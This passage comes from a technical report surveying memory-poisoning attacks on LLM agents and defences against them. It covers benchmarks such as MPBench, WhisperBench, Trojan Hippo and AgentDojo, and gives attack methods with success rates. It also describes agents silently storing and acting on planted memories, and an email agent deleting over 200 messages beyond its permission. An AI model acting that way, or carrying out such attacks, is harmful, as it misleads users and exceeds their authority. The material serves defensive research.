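Dash and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the hostile text contains a recognisable pattern. Command-like text contains an instruction to save something or to behave differently from now on. Fact-like text contains only a false statement, for example about a company policy that doesn't exist, a preference the user never had or a past task that supposedly went well. The agent stores the statement because it follows a standing policy of saving information that seems useful.

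A supplier's email might say that invoices now go to a different address. An honest supplier and an impostor could write the same sentence, so the assistant can't decide from the wording alone whether to save it. The assistant needs other evidence, such as a verified supplier record or confirmation from the user.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant saved a fake booking provider as a fact and later recommended it. The false information was in hidden text on a web page. A separate program had converted the page to plain text before the model read it, so the model could not distinguish hidden text from visible text.

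The distinction between commands and facts isn't always clear. Dash and colleagues count repeated claims as command-like, even when every sentence is a plain statement, because repetition is a detectable pattern.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent works on an ordinary task, such as managing email or reading a document, and some of the material it reads contains hostile text. A judging model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's message. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the false entry influences the response.

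They ran the cases on OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download. In the table, the "used" figures include only cases in which the agent had stored the entry.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to remember something (command-like) | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
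| Request that takes effect when the user agrees to something (command-like) | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim (command-like) | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact or preference (fact-like) | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past task (fact-like) | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| False step in a new procedure (fact-like) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
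| Average | 34.2% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives an average rate for the whole sequence of about 5 percent on OpenClaw and 43 percent on HERMES. Both ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software and prompts around it.

HERMES stores memories more readily than OpenClaw because its retention policy is more permissive and it condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a threshold hostile material can easily reach. The gap is widest for false facts, which HERMES stored almost eight times as often. HERMES also puts its whole memory snapshot in the system prompt at the start of each session. In the version Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model called a search tool, so a false entry could sit unused. OpenClaw also has no channel for turning tasks into procedures, which removes one type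 of attack.

These features presumably help HERMES remember what its user wants it to. MPBench doesn't measure how much usefulness OpenClaw loses by being cautious, so the results can't show which agent balances usefulness and caution better.

The second row of the table shows a risk of relying on consent. The user really does say "yes", but to a different question, and the agent treats that answer as permission to change its memory.

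The exact rates may not carry over to real products. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and in the email, Slack and web cases they supplied the hostile text directly instead of having the agent retrieve it. They also labelled the text as untrusted, which may have helped the agents resist it.

### Injection detectors on memory attacks

Dash and colleagues also tested four screening methods developed for ordinary prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks each method detected and how often it flagged harmless content.

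| Screening method | All attacks | Command-like attacks | Fact-like attacks | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor did best, helped by a much larger model than the others used, but it still missed more than half of the fact-like attacks. Its overall detection rate of 68 percent also depends on the mix of attacks in this test, about 60 percent of which were command-like, judging from the figures. If an attacker used only false statements, the rate would be closer to 43 percent.

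Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of fact-like ones from 18.3 to 46.7 percent, but it also caused more false alarms and made detection of commands slightly worse. An adapted version of PromptArmor did worse overall than the original. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. This is plausible for false statements, which may be worded exactly like true ones. However, PromptArmor ran on Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, and its accuracy on ordinary injections depends heavily on the model, so a newer one might detect more memory attacks.

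### From database access to a shared document

The first well-known attacks on agent memory required considerable access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the attacker could insert entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base and knew how the agent searched its memory. The attack also needed a special phrase to appear in the user's request. Under these conditions, poisoning less than 0.1 percent of the entries made the agent retrieve a hostile one 82 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63 percent of the time.

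Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user could affect other users because they all shared one memory bank. The attacker got false records into the memory in 98.2 percent of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8 percent. The attack is a threat to shared agents, such as one that answers questions for a whole hospital, but a stranger can't normally talk to someone else's email assistant as a user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore calls the assumptions behind such attacks impractical.

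In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls only one document, which the user asks the assistant to read. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory may have no effect until a relevant request comes up. To test the first stage, they paired documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of the 700 pairs, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details, and 200 concerned how an agent should carry out tasks. All used the same attack template.

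They then tested recall and use separately, with 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. Every model therefore had the same number of cases, even those that had resisted storing the memories. The table shows how often each model stored a false memory when it controlled its own memory, and how often a recalled memory affected its response to a related request.

| Model | Stored: preferences and beliefs | Stored: ways of acting | Used in conversation | Used in agent tasks |
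|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best at refusing to store false memories about how to act, but it still used such memories in 60 percent of related tasks once they were stored. In conversation, GPT-5.4 stored almost every false preference or belief, but fewer than half of those it recalled affected its response. Resisting a suspicious document therefore seems to be a different ability from doubting a memory that is already stored.

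The attacks depended heavily on whether the new request was related to the false memory. A separate model that selected memories recalled the false one at least 90 percent of the time for related requests and 3 to 18 percent of the time for unrelated ones. With related requests, the full attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of conversations and 3.0 to 66.0 percent of agent tasks, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5 percent of the time.

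The software affected the results here, as it did in MPBench. Every model resisted attacks better when a separate program decided after the conversation what to save, although most attacks on most models still worked. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything under a set-up modelled on ChatGPT's, but less under set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of these commercial systems, sometimes from leaked prompts, so they also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. The attacks planted a memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude and 22 times in Kimi. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but we can't tell from it how common the problem is, because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. All six models are at least half a year old, and their successors may do better.

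### MemGhost's single email

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to the email assistant. Its benchmark, WhisperBench, sends one hostile email to a real mail server, where it sits among harmless messages until a personal agent checks the inbox. The attacker gets no feedback and can't try again. The false memories the attacker tries to plant include both facts and preferences, and could affect the user's health, money, security, information or work.

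WhisperBench defines success more strictly than MPBench. The agent must store the false memory, say nothing to the user that reveals it, and then act on it in a later session. Zhang and colleagues used a simulated agent to train a small model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They trained it on 52 of the 108 cases and tested it on the other 56.

When the agent checked mail in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5 percent of test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4 percent against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked the agent to check the mail, the rates were 75.0 and 48.2 percent. Five types of handwritten attack, adapted to the same goal, never achieved full success against either model. Testing with only those attacks would have made both agents look safe.

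Attackers benefit when an agent works in the background, because it may not send the user any message. In a conversation, the agent's replies sometimes reveal the attack. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2 percent of conversations, but the attack's full success rate was only 21.4 percent, largely because the model tended to include its reasoning in its visible replies. Zhang and colleagues note that agents that do more work without commentary may make silent changes harder to notice.

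The headline figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept only those in which a false memory, inserted by hand, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This made the third requirement easier to meet, at least for that agent. The test also placed the email directly in the inbox, past any spam filter, and gave each agent a clean workspace instead of months of notes about its user.

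### When a stored entry has no effect

Yang and colleagues tested what happens over a longer period with MemoryDojo, which they published in November 2026. It contains 155 sequences of everyday tasks, some as long as 60 sessions. Hostile text appears once, in the result of a tool call, and the agent then continues working. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model.

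With simple attacks and tasks of one kind, four of the five systems stored some form of the hostile text in at least 97 percent of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61 percent, possibly because it extracts individual facts and discards the rest. But the agent behaved as the attacker intended in only 8 to 21 percent of later tasks. One reason is that the systems didn't always recall what they had stored. In one run, Graphiti stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned a list of related facts that left it out. Even when a system recalled the text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0.

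Attacks tuned to each memory system were more effective, affecting 9 to 46 percent of later tasks. A long harmless history made attacks less effective. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed several kinds of task, the attacks affected between 0 and 5.3 percent of later tasks, because the system had many other entries to recall besides the false one. Letta, which had been among the systems most vulnerable to tuned attacks, showed no later effect in this test.

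These low rates are less reassuring than they look, because most tasks have nothing to do with any particular false memory, and even a successful attack will affect few of them. An attacker who wants a copy of an invoice, for example, only needs to influence a task that involves the invoice. With the system called Memora, the attack still affected at least one later task in 45 percent of the runs with a long history.

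### Promotional memories in the wild

There is much less evidence from real use, and most of it concerns marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to influence what assistants remember. Such a button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page and another to remember the company as a trustworthy source or favour it in future.

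Microsoft's security team found these prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It counted about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as a way to make websites more prominent in AI answers.

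The buttons use the explicit-instruction channel. When the user clicks one, the assistant receives the company's words as the user's own message, much as it does with pasted text. The usual distinction between the user and a stranger therefore doesn't identify the words as a stranger's, and a screen that checks only emails, web pages and tool results would never examine them.

Microsoft's figures count attempts. They don't show how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical.

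The count also leaves out buttons whose links did not appear in the email Microsoft examined. The search queries Microsoft published for its customers look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they would find openly worded requests but miss a false statement containing none of those words.

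## Protecting stored preferences when they are written, retrieved and used

A defence can stop a false preference when the agent stores it, recalls it or acts on it. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) compares defences at all three points, using an email assistant much like the one in this report. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction that the assistant saves. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions money, health, law, tax or identity documents, when the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker.

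The assistant can read, search, send, answer and forward mail. Das and colleagues gave it one of four memory designs at a time:

- An explicit list, which the agent edits with a memory tool. The software copies the whole list into the system prompt at every turn.
- Mem0, in which a separate model extracts facts from the conversation and the software recalls the ten most relevant.
- Retrieval memory, which cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and recalls the eight closest to the user's message.
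- A sliding window, which keeps the full history in the model's context and drops the oldest text when space runs out.

An automated search used the agent's responses to rewrite the attack email for each topic, memory design and defence. The researchers then tested the best version on four new cases for each of the five topics. Each success rate is therefore based on 20 cases, so one case changes it by 5 percentage points.

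With no defence, the attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions. It succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and in 15 to 85 percent on GPT-5-mini. These figures are rough because the success rate depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. Across 20 random orders, the rate with retrieval memory had a standard deviation of 43 points.

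MemoryDojo found much smaller effects after a long harmless history because it averaged over all later tasks, whereas Das and colleagues measured only the session in which the user raised the topic the attacker was waiting for.

### Four defences and what they break

The first two defences act at storage, the third mainly at recall and the fourth at the harmful action.

- **Store only the user's words.** The software saves what the user typed and discards the agent's replies and all tool results.
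- **Store nothing after untrusted reading.** Once the agent has opened or searched the inbox, nothing from that session enters memory.
- **Shorten entries.** The software limits each entry to 80 characters, so a planted instruction is likely to lose its end or come back in pieces.
- **Block sending after untrusted recall.** Every entry carries a label, trusted or untrusted, from the session that produced it. A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads the inbox or recalls an untrusted entry, and the software then refuses every call that sends mail.

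The last defence extends information-flow control across sessions. When the agent reads the hostile email, that session becomes untrusted, so the instruction it saves gets an untrusted label. If the agent recalls the instruction months later, the label makes the new session untrusted too, and the software blocks the email to the attacker. Das and colleagues prove formally that this works however the attacker words the instruction. Their proof covers leaks through the sending tools, but the defence doesn't stop a false entry from distorting an answer.

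The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval memory. Utility covers seven kinds of harmless task, such as recalling a fact the user mentioned or answering an email.

| Defence | Attack success | Mean utility | Harmonic mean | Tasks that suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% | None |
| Store only the user's words | 5% | 89% | 70% | Recalling the agent's own suggestions, which falls from 95% to 25% |
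| Store nothing after untrusted reading | 5% | 71% | 0% | Remembering anything from a session that read mail, which falls to 0% |
| Shorten entries | 30% | 89% | 88% | Replies that draw on memory, which fall to 70–75% |
| Block sending after untrusted recall | 0% | 71% | 0% | Replying to mail, which falls to 0% |

Two defences share a mean of 89 percent and two share 71 percent, although they damage different tasks. The harmonic mean shows whether the damage is concentrated. If u₁ to u₇ are the success rates for the seven kinds of task, then

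harmonic mean = 7 ÷ (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇).

When the software stores only the user's words, utility stays at 100 percent for six kinds of task and falls to 25 percent for one. The ordinary mean is (6 × 100 + 25) ÷ 7 ≈ 89, while the harmonic mean is 7 ÷ (6/100 + 1/25) = 70. As utility for any one kind of task approaches zero, the harmonic mean does too, because the reciprocal of that utility grows without limit. A developer can therefore notice when an assistant with 71 percent mean utility can no longer reply to email. However, the harmonic mean is zero whether the assistant fails completely at one kind of task or at six.

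The 5 percent of attacks that still succeeded on Gemini may not be a failure of the memory defences. One attack in 20 also succeeded against an assistant with no memory, possibly because it read the hostile email again. The utility reported for the sending block may also be too high. One of the seven tasks, replying to an email with details from earlier sessions, involves both reading the inbox and sending. Das and colleagues expected the block to stop this task, but their results show the task succeeding every time. If it had failed, mean utility would be 56 percent.

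The memory design also limits which defences can work. Shortening entries did not reduce attack success against Gemini's explicit list, which stayed at 85 percent. Storing only the user's words isn't possible with that design, because the agent writes the entries itself and planted text can influence what it writes.

### Choosing by the tasks people do

A company should weight each kind of task by how often its users need it. Das and colleagues found no public data on what people ask email assistants with memory to do, so they invented three profiles. Applying their weights to the results for Gemini with retrieval memory gives these utilities:

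| Defence | Mostly recall | Balanced | Mostly email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Store only the user's words | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Store nothing after untrusted reading | 91.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Shorten entries | 94.3% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Block sending after untrusted recall | 90.1% | 83.6% | 72.3% |

Das and colleagues recommend storing nothing after the assistant reads untrusted content for the first profile, and storing only the user's words for the other two. This seems reasonable, although long-term recall makes up at least 30 percent of every profile, and a real office might need it much less. If an assistant never sends mail, blocking sending removes nothing it needs and guarantees that no data leaves by mail.

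The email assistant fits the third profile, so it should start by storing only what the user types. It would not store its own suggestions, such as a study plan it drafted, unless the user repeated or explicitly approved them. Pasted text would remain a weakness.

The strict labels would be a poor default for this assistant. It reads mail in almost every session, so nearly everything it stored would soon be labelled untrusted, including things the user said after it opened the inbox.

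### At storage

A less drastic defence is to check each entry before saving it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes AM-Sentry, which applies a saving policy at one of three levels of strictness and can also screen entries when the agent recalls them. It targets attacks such as an email falsely announcing a colleague's new address. The paper reports that attacks succeeded far less often, with little loss of utility.

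However, checking entries one at a time cannot catch all harmful content. *MemPoison* (2026) found that screening at storage often stops entries that are harmful by themselves, but misses fragments that look plausible separately and do harm only when the agent recalls them together. Screening also misses entries that stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them.

The agent can also corrupt a true statement without an attacker. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a claim's source when a model condenses a conversation into memory. If a third party mentions that the user lives in Seattle, the agent may store "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had said it.

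Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not speak for the user. Seven models then condensed the conversations, each under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems. On average, the models stored 17.8 percent of the unauthorised claims in a form that implied too much authority and 8.2 percent with the source intact. They left out the other 74.0 percent, which is the main reason the error rate was low. When the models were told to keep the claim, the error rate rose to 55.8 percent. Telling them to preserve the source as well reduced it to 9.9 percent.

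Permissions are especially easy to distort. In February 2026, an email agent's software condensed a conversation and lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) cite this case in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, which measures how often ordinary memory updates create permissions that nobody gave.

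Seven models kept notes on changing permissions for purchases, security work and trades, and two other models acted on the notes. There were outdated statements and remarks by people without the authority to grant permissions, but no attacks.

| How the model kept its notes | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
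| Free text, updated after each session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated after each session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three sessions | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Structured records made errors easier to find but didn't prevent them. Once the notes contained a false permission, the acting models used it in 99.0 percent of trials. Rebuilding the notes from the original history helped, but it used up to three times as many input tokens, and the benefit could disappear quickly. In one small test, 2.5 percent of unauthorised requests went through when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1 percent went through when two more updates followed the rebuild. For the email assistant, keeping the user's permissions and restrictions word for word, outside any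 notes that a model rewrites, would be safer.

### At recall

A screen at recall can catch entries that were harmless when stored but have since become outdated or suspicious. However, it usually has less information to work with than a screen at storage. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of both kinds of screen when nobody is attacking. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the agent and both screens, on five long conversations with 255 questions, three times each.

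The storage screen received each message with its speaker's name and blocked 0.4 percent of them. The recall screen received only the stored sentence, without the original message or the user's question, and dropped 2.2 percent of the memories it checked. Because it checked ten memories for every question, it dropped at least one for 14.9 percent of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason to drop only two.

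Neither screen measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, but the study could have missed a loss of two or three points. The storage screen increased the agent's token use by 1.5 percent and the recall screen by 3.0 percent. Bhowmik also tested a rule that blocks messages from anyone but the user. The software treated every message as the user's, so the rule never blocked anything. The test therefore found no effect on performance, but it doesn't show whether the rule would reduce performance in a real inbox.

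Storing each entry with its source gives the agent better evidence. Zhan and colleagues use three labels. "Authorized" entries come from the user and may support an action. "Attested" entries record what a trusted source reported, but not what the user wants. For example, a calendar can show that Tuesday is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. The agent can use "unendorsed" entries as background, but it needs the user's approval before acting on them.

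In a test of the labels, seven models received a stored claim and a task that depended on it. When the claim had no source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3 percent of cases and the permitted one in 49.4 percent, so they made almost no distinction between the two. Naming the source in the text of the entry reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5 percent. Adding a formal label as well reduced them to 2.7 percent, while the models still carried out 53.9 percent of the permitted actions.

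They also tested the whole process with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using another model, Qwen3.7-Max, to identify which message each entry came from. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted ones went from 139 to 140. This is encouraging, but nobody attacked the model that identified the sources. If a stranger's email could cause it to label a claim as coming from the user, that label would make the attack stronger.

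### At the harmful action

Many systems check whether an agent may use a tool, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that they almost never check the memory that prompted the agent to use it. An assistant with permission to send mail can therefore send it to an address from a poisoned note in its memory.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) connects the two checks. The software labels each entry by the channel it arrived through, such as the user's keyboard, a verified tool or an outside email, and ignores any claims in the text about itself. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry is also untrusted, including a summary in the agent's own words or the output of a trusted tool that used the entry. Repeating a claim in several emails doesn't make it more trusted.

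Suppose an email gives a new address for the user's accountant, and the assistant makes a note of it. A month later the user asks the assistant to send the accountant some invoices. The software then makes these checks:

1. It identifies the value that matters, here the recipient's address.
2. If no untrusted memory supplied the address, it allows the message.
3. If one did, it looks for at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the address, such as the company's contact register and its accounting system.
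4. If it doesn't find two, it asks the user. The approval covers this one message to this one address, and any change cancels it.
5. Without approval, it refuses.

Louck tested the method on eight models from six companies. Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time and attacks that disguised an entry's origin 68 percent. A model that judged the content of entries stopped the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones. A system that traced how entries derived from one another also stopped the direct attacks but let through 47 percent of the disguised ones. Louck's method stopped every attack of both kinds and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. It also cut the success rate of a version of the Trojan Hippo attack from 78 percent to zero.

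The zeros follow largely from the design, because the software blocks any action whose key value came from untrusted memory and has not been confirmed. The comparisons with other defences are less informative because Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats memory as clean, so it could not have done better than no defence. A more useful test removed the route by which outside information can become trusted. Security stayed perfect, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 percent.

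Louck also verified the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The check covered a small version with three memory slots and two sessions, and a partly handwritten argument extends the result to any number of slots and sessions. The guarantee depends on correct channel labels and covers only consequential actions such as payments, messages and changed settings, so an untrusted entry can still bias an answer.

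### Permissions after a conversation is summarised

Labels can also disappear within one long session. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context, the software has a model summarise the earlier part, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

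Compaction undermines tools such as Progent, which work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. After compaction, the latest "user message" is a model's summary that may quote documents and strangers. Progent normally sets permissions once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write new rules for each request, because the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks without new rules and 41 with them.

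In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice stated a different account number as fact. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules written from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91 percent of cases, or 59 percent when a stronger model wrote the rules. Rules written from the user's own messages never allowed it.

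The remedy is to have the agent read the summary while the permission checker gets the user's messages word for word. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each message on arrival, and before writing new rules it verifies that the list of messages is complete and in order. If anything is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions for that turn. Across 40 attacked tasks, 7 attacks succeeded without this check, and none succeeded with it when the agent worked from the summary. The check takes less than half a millisecond per request.

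OpenAI has made a simpler change. Since 15 October 2026, the Codex component that reviews risky actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues altered a stored summary to include a request the user had never made, the earlier version of the component approved 5 of 33 hostile actions and the later version approved none.

Fei and colleagues studied single sessions, but they note that memory can substitute other people's words for the user's in the same way. Storing the user's instructions verbatim and separately from the agent's notes would help in both cases.

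### A true preference from an untrusted email

If a colleague writes, accurately, that the user dislikes meetings before ten, a good human assistant would remember it. But someone who wanted to keep the user out of an early meeting could write the same sentence.

Fei and colleagues proved that no amount of clever reading can solve this problem. For any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it,

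share of genuine claims accepted − share of forged claims accepted ≤ TV,

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between what the system reads when the claim is genuine and when it is forged. If the distance is 0.2, a system that accepts 95 percent of genuine claims must accept at least 75 percent of forged ones. If the forger imitates genuine messages perfectly, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often. Only evidence from outside the text can help.

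Both of Das and colleagues' storage rules would lose the preference in Anna's message, while Zhan and colleagues' defence would keep it as an unendorsed entry. Louck's rule would let the assistant mention the preference but not act on it without confirmation, and independent trusted sources rarely exist for someone's tastes.

It is probably best to store the claim with its source ("Anna wrote on 3 March that you dislike meetings before ten") and ask the user about it when it first matters. The question should quote the claim and name its source. If the user agrees, the software can record a new preference in the user's own words. Until then, the assistant could use the claim to suggest a time but not to decline an invitation.

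The assistant should require more confirmation for details that could do more harm if they are wrong. A mistaken meeting time is a nuisance that the user will soon notice, but a false bank account could cost them money. The harm from a false preference about what to show the user falls between these, and a check on actions may never catch it. The assistant should therefore ask the user before an outside claim changes how it filters or ranks mail.

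### Microsoft's published practice

In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot and listed five principles for its future work. The table compares these principles with the protections Microsoft says are available.

| Principle | What Microsoft describes as available |
|---|---|
| Establish the user's intent and the entry's source before storing it | Classifiers remove planted instructions, and a check called Task Adherence compares explicit memory writes with what the user wanted |
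| Enforce limits outside the model | Separation between customers' data and company-wide settings for memory |
| Judge entries again at recall for relevance, age and tampering | No specific check |
| Give security teams a full record | A log entry when a memory changes, which analysts can search and use for alerts |
| Let users review, edit and delete memories | Search and removal through the company's compliance tools |

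The protections are strongest at storage. Microsoft says Copilot "is designed to run" Task Adherence on every explicit write, but doesn't say whether this covers memories that the system infers. It doesn't mention source labels on stored entries. Copilot already logs changes to memories, but tracing a memory from its source document to its later effects is still a goal. Microsoft publishes no success rates for any of these protections, and their availability depends on the customer's licence and settings.

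The principles themselves agree well with the research. The labels in *Trojan Hippo* and Louck's method are effective because they are enforced outside the model. Judging entries again at recall is harder to do well, and in Bhowmik's study it led to needless removals.

### What users can see and change

According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a saved memory, and users can view, change or delete individual memories, or turn memory off. OpenAI also lists sources for personalised answers. These sources can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email, and users may be able to open the source or correct the memory from the list. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer.

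These controls are useful, but they rely on the user to spot a problem. Users can easily miss a notice while doing another task, and a plausible false preference doesn't look wrong in a long list. Das and colleagues point out that retrieval memories typically give users no way to inspect what the system has stored.

A summary of stored preferences is quicker to read than a list of individual entries, but it makes it harder to check one entry or find out where it came from. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users objected to a summary replacing individual entries. One had used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of exact standing instructions.

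For the email assistant, each preference should have its own line showing its exact wording, its source, the date and whether the user confirmed it. Unconfirmed preferences from outside sources should appear first. The user could then regularly check a few doubtful entries instead of rereading every stored preference.

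## Testing the defences and responding to a breach

To find out whether a stranger could still change a user's confirmed preferences, testers have to attack the assistant and count how often the attacks work, because even a neat list of preferences doesn't show this. The count depends heavily on the tasks, the attacks and the number of attempts.

### AgentDojo

Most of the defences covered so far faced the same test. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings with invented data: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives

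40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

A later version has 949, according to *AutoPI* (2026).

In each case, the software places the attacker's text where the agent will read it during the user's task, for example in the body of an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks in the simulated accounts whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

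AgentDojo measures three rates. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when it isn't attacked. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the job even then, a failed attack is not evidence that the defence works. This check mattered in 2024, when the tested models solved less than 66 percent of the tasks without an attack, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

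Debenedetti and colleagues wanted other researchers to add new attacks to their benchmark, including ones adapted to particular defences. Most instead used the fixed attacks that came with it. These attacks now fail against some models even without a defence. In *AutoDojo*, the standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases.

### What AgentDyn and AutoDojo changed

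AgentDojo's tasks also make strict defences look more practical than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. The content the agent reads rarely contains helpful instructions. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan, or makes it ignore every outside instruction, therefore loses little performance on the benchmark. On a real website, the same defence might make the agent ignore a request to log in before paying.

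AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an advertising banner. The table shows some results for GPT-4o over 560 attack cases. The DRIFT defence makes a plan first and has a model judge any departures from it.

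| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A test should measure how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks the defence stops, because CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The test should also measure utility under attack. PromptGuard 2 hardly interferes in normal use, but when it raises an alarm it discards the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. Meta SecAlign had the best balance, completing 55.0 percent of tasks when there were no attacks, with an attack success rate of 9.0 percent.

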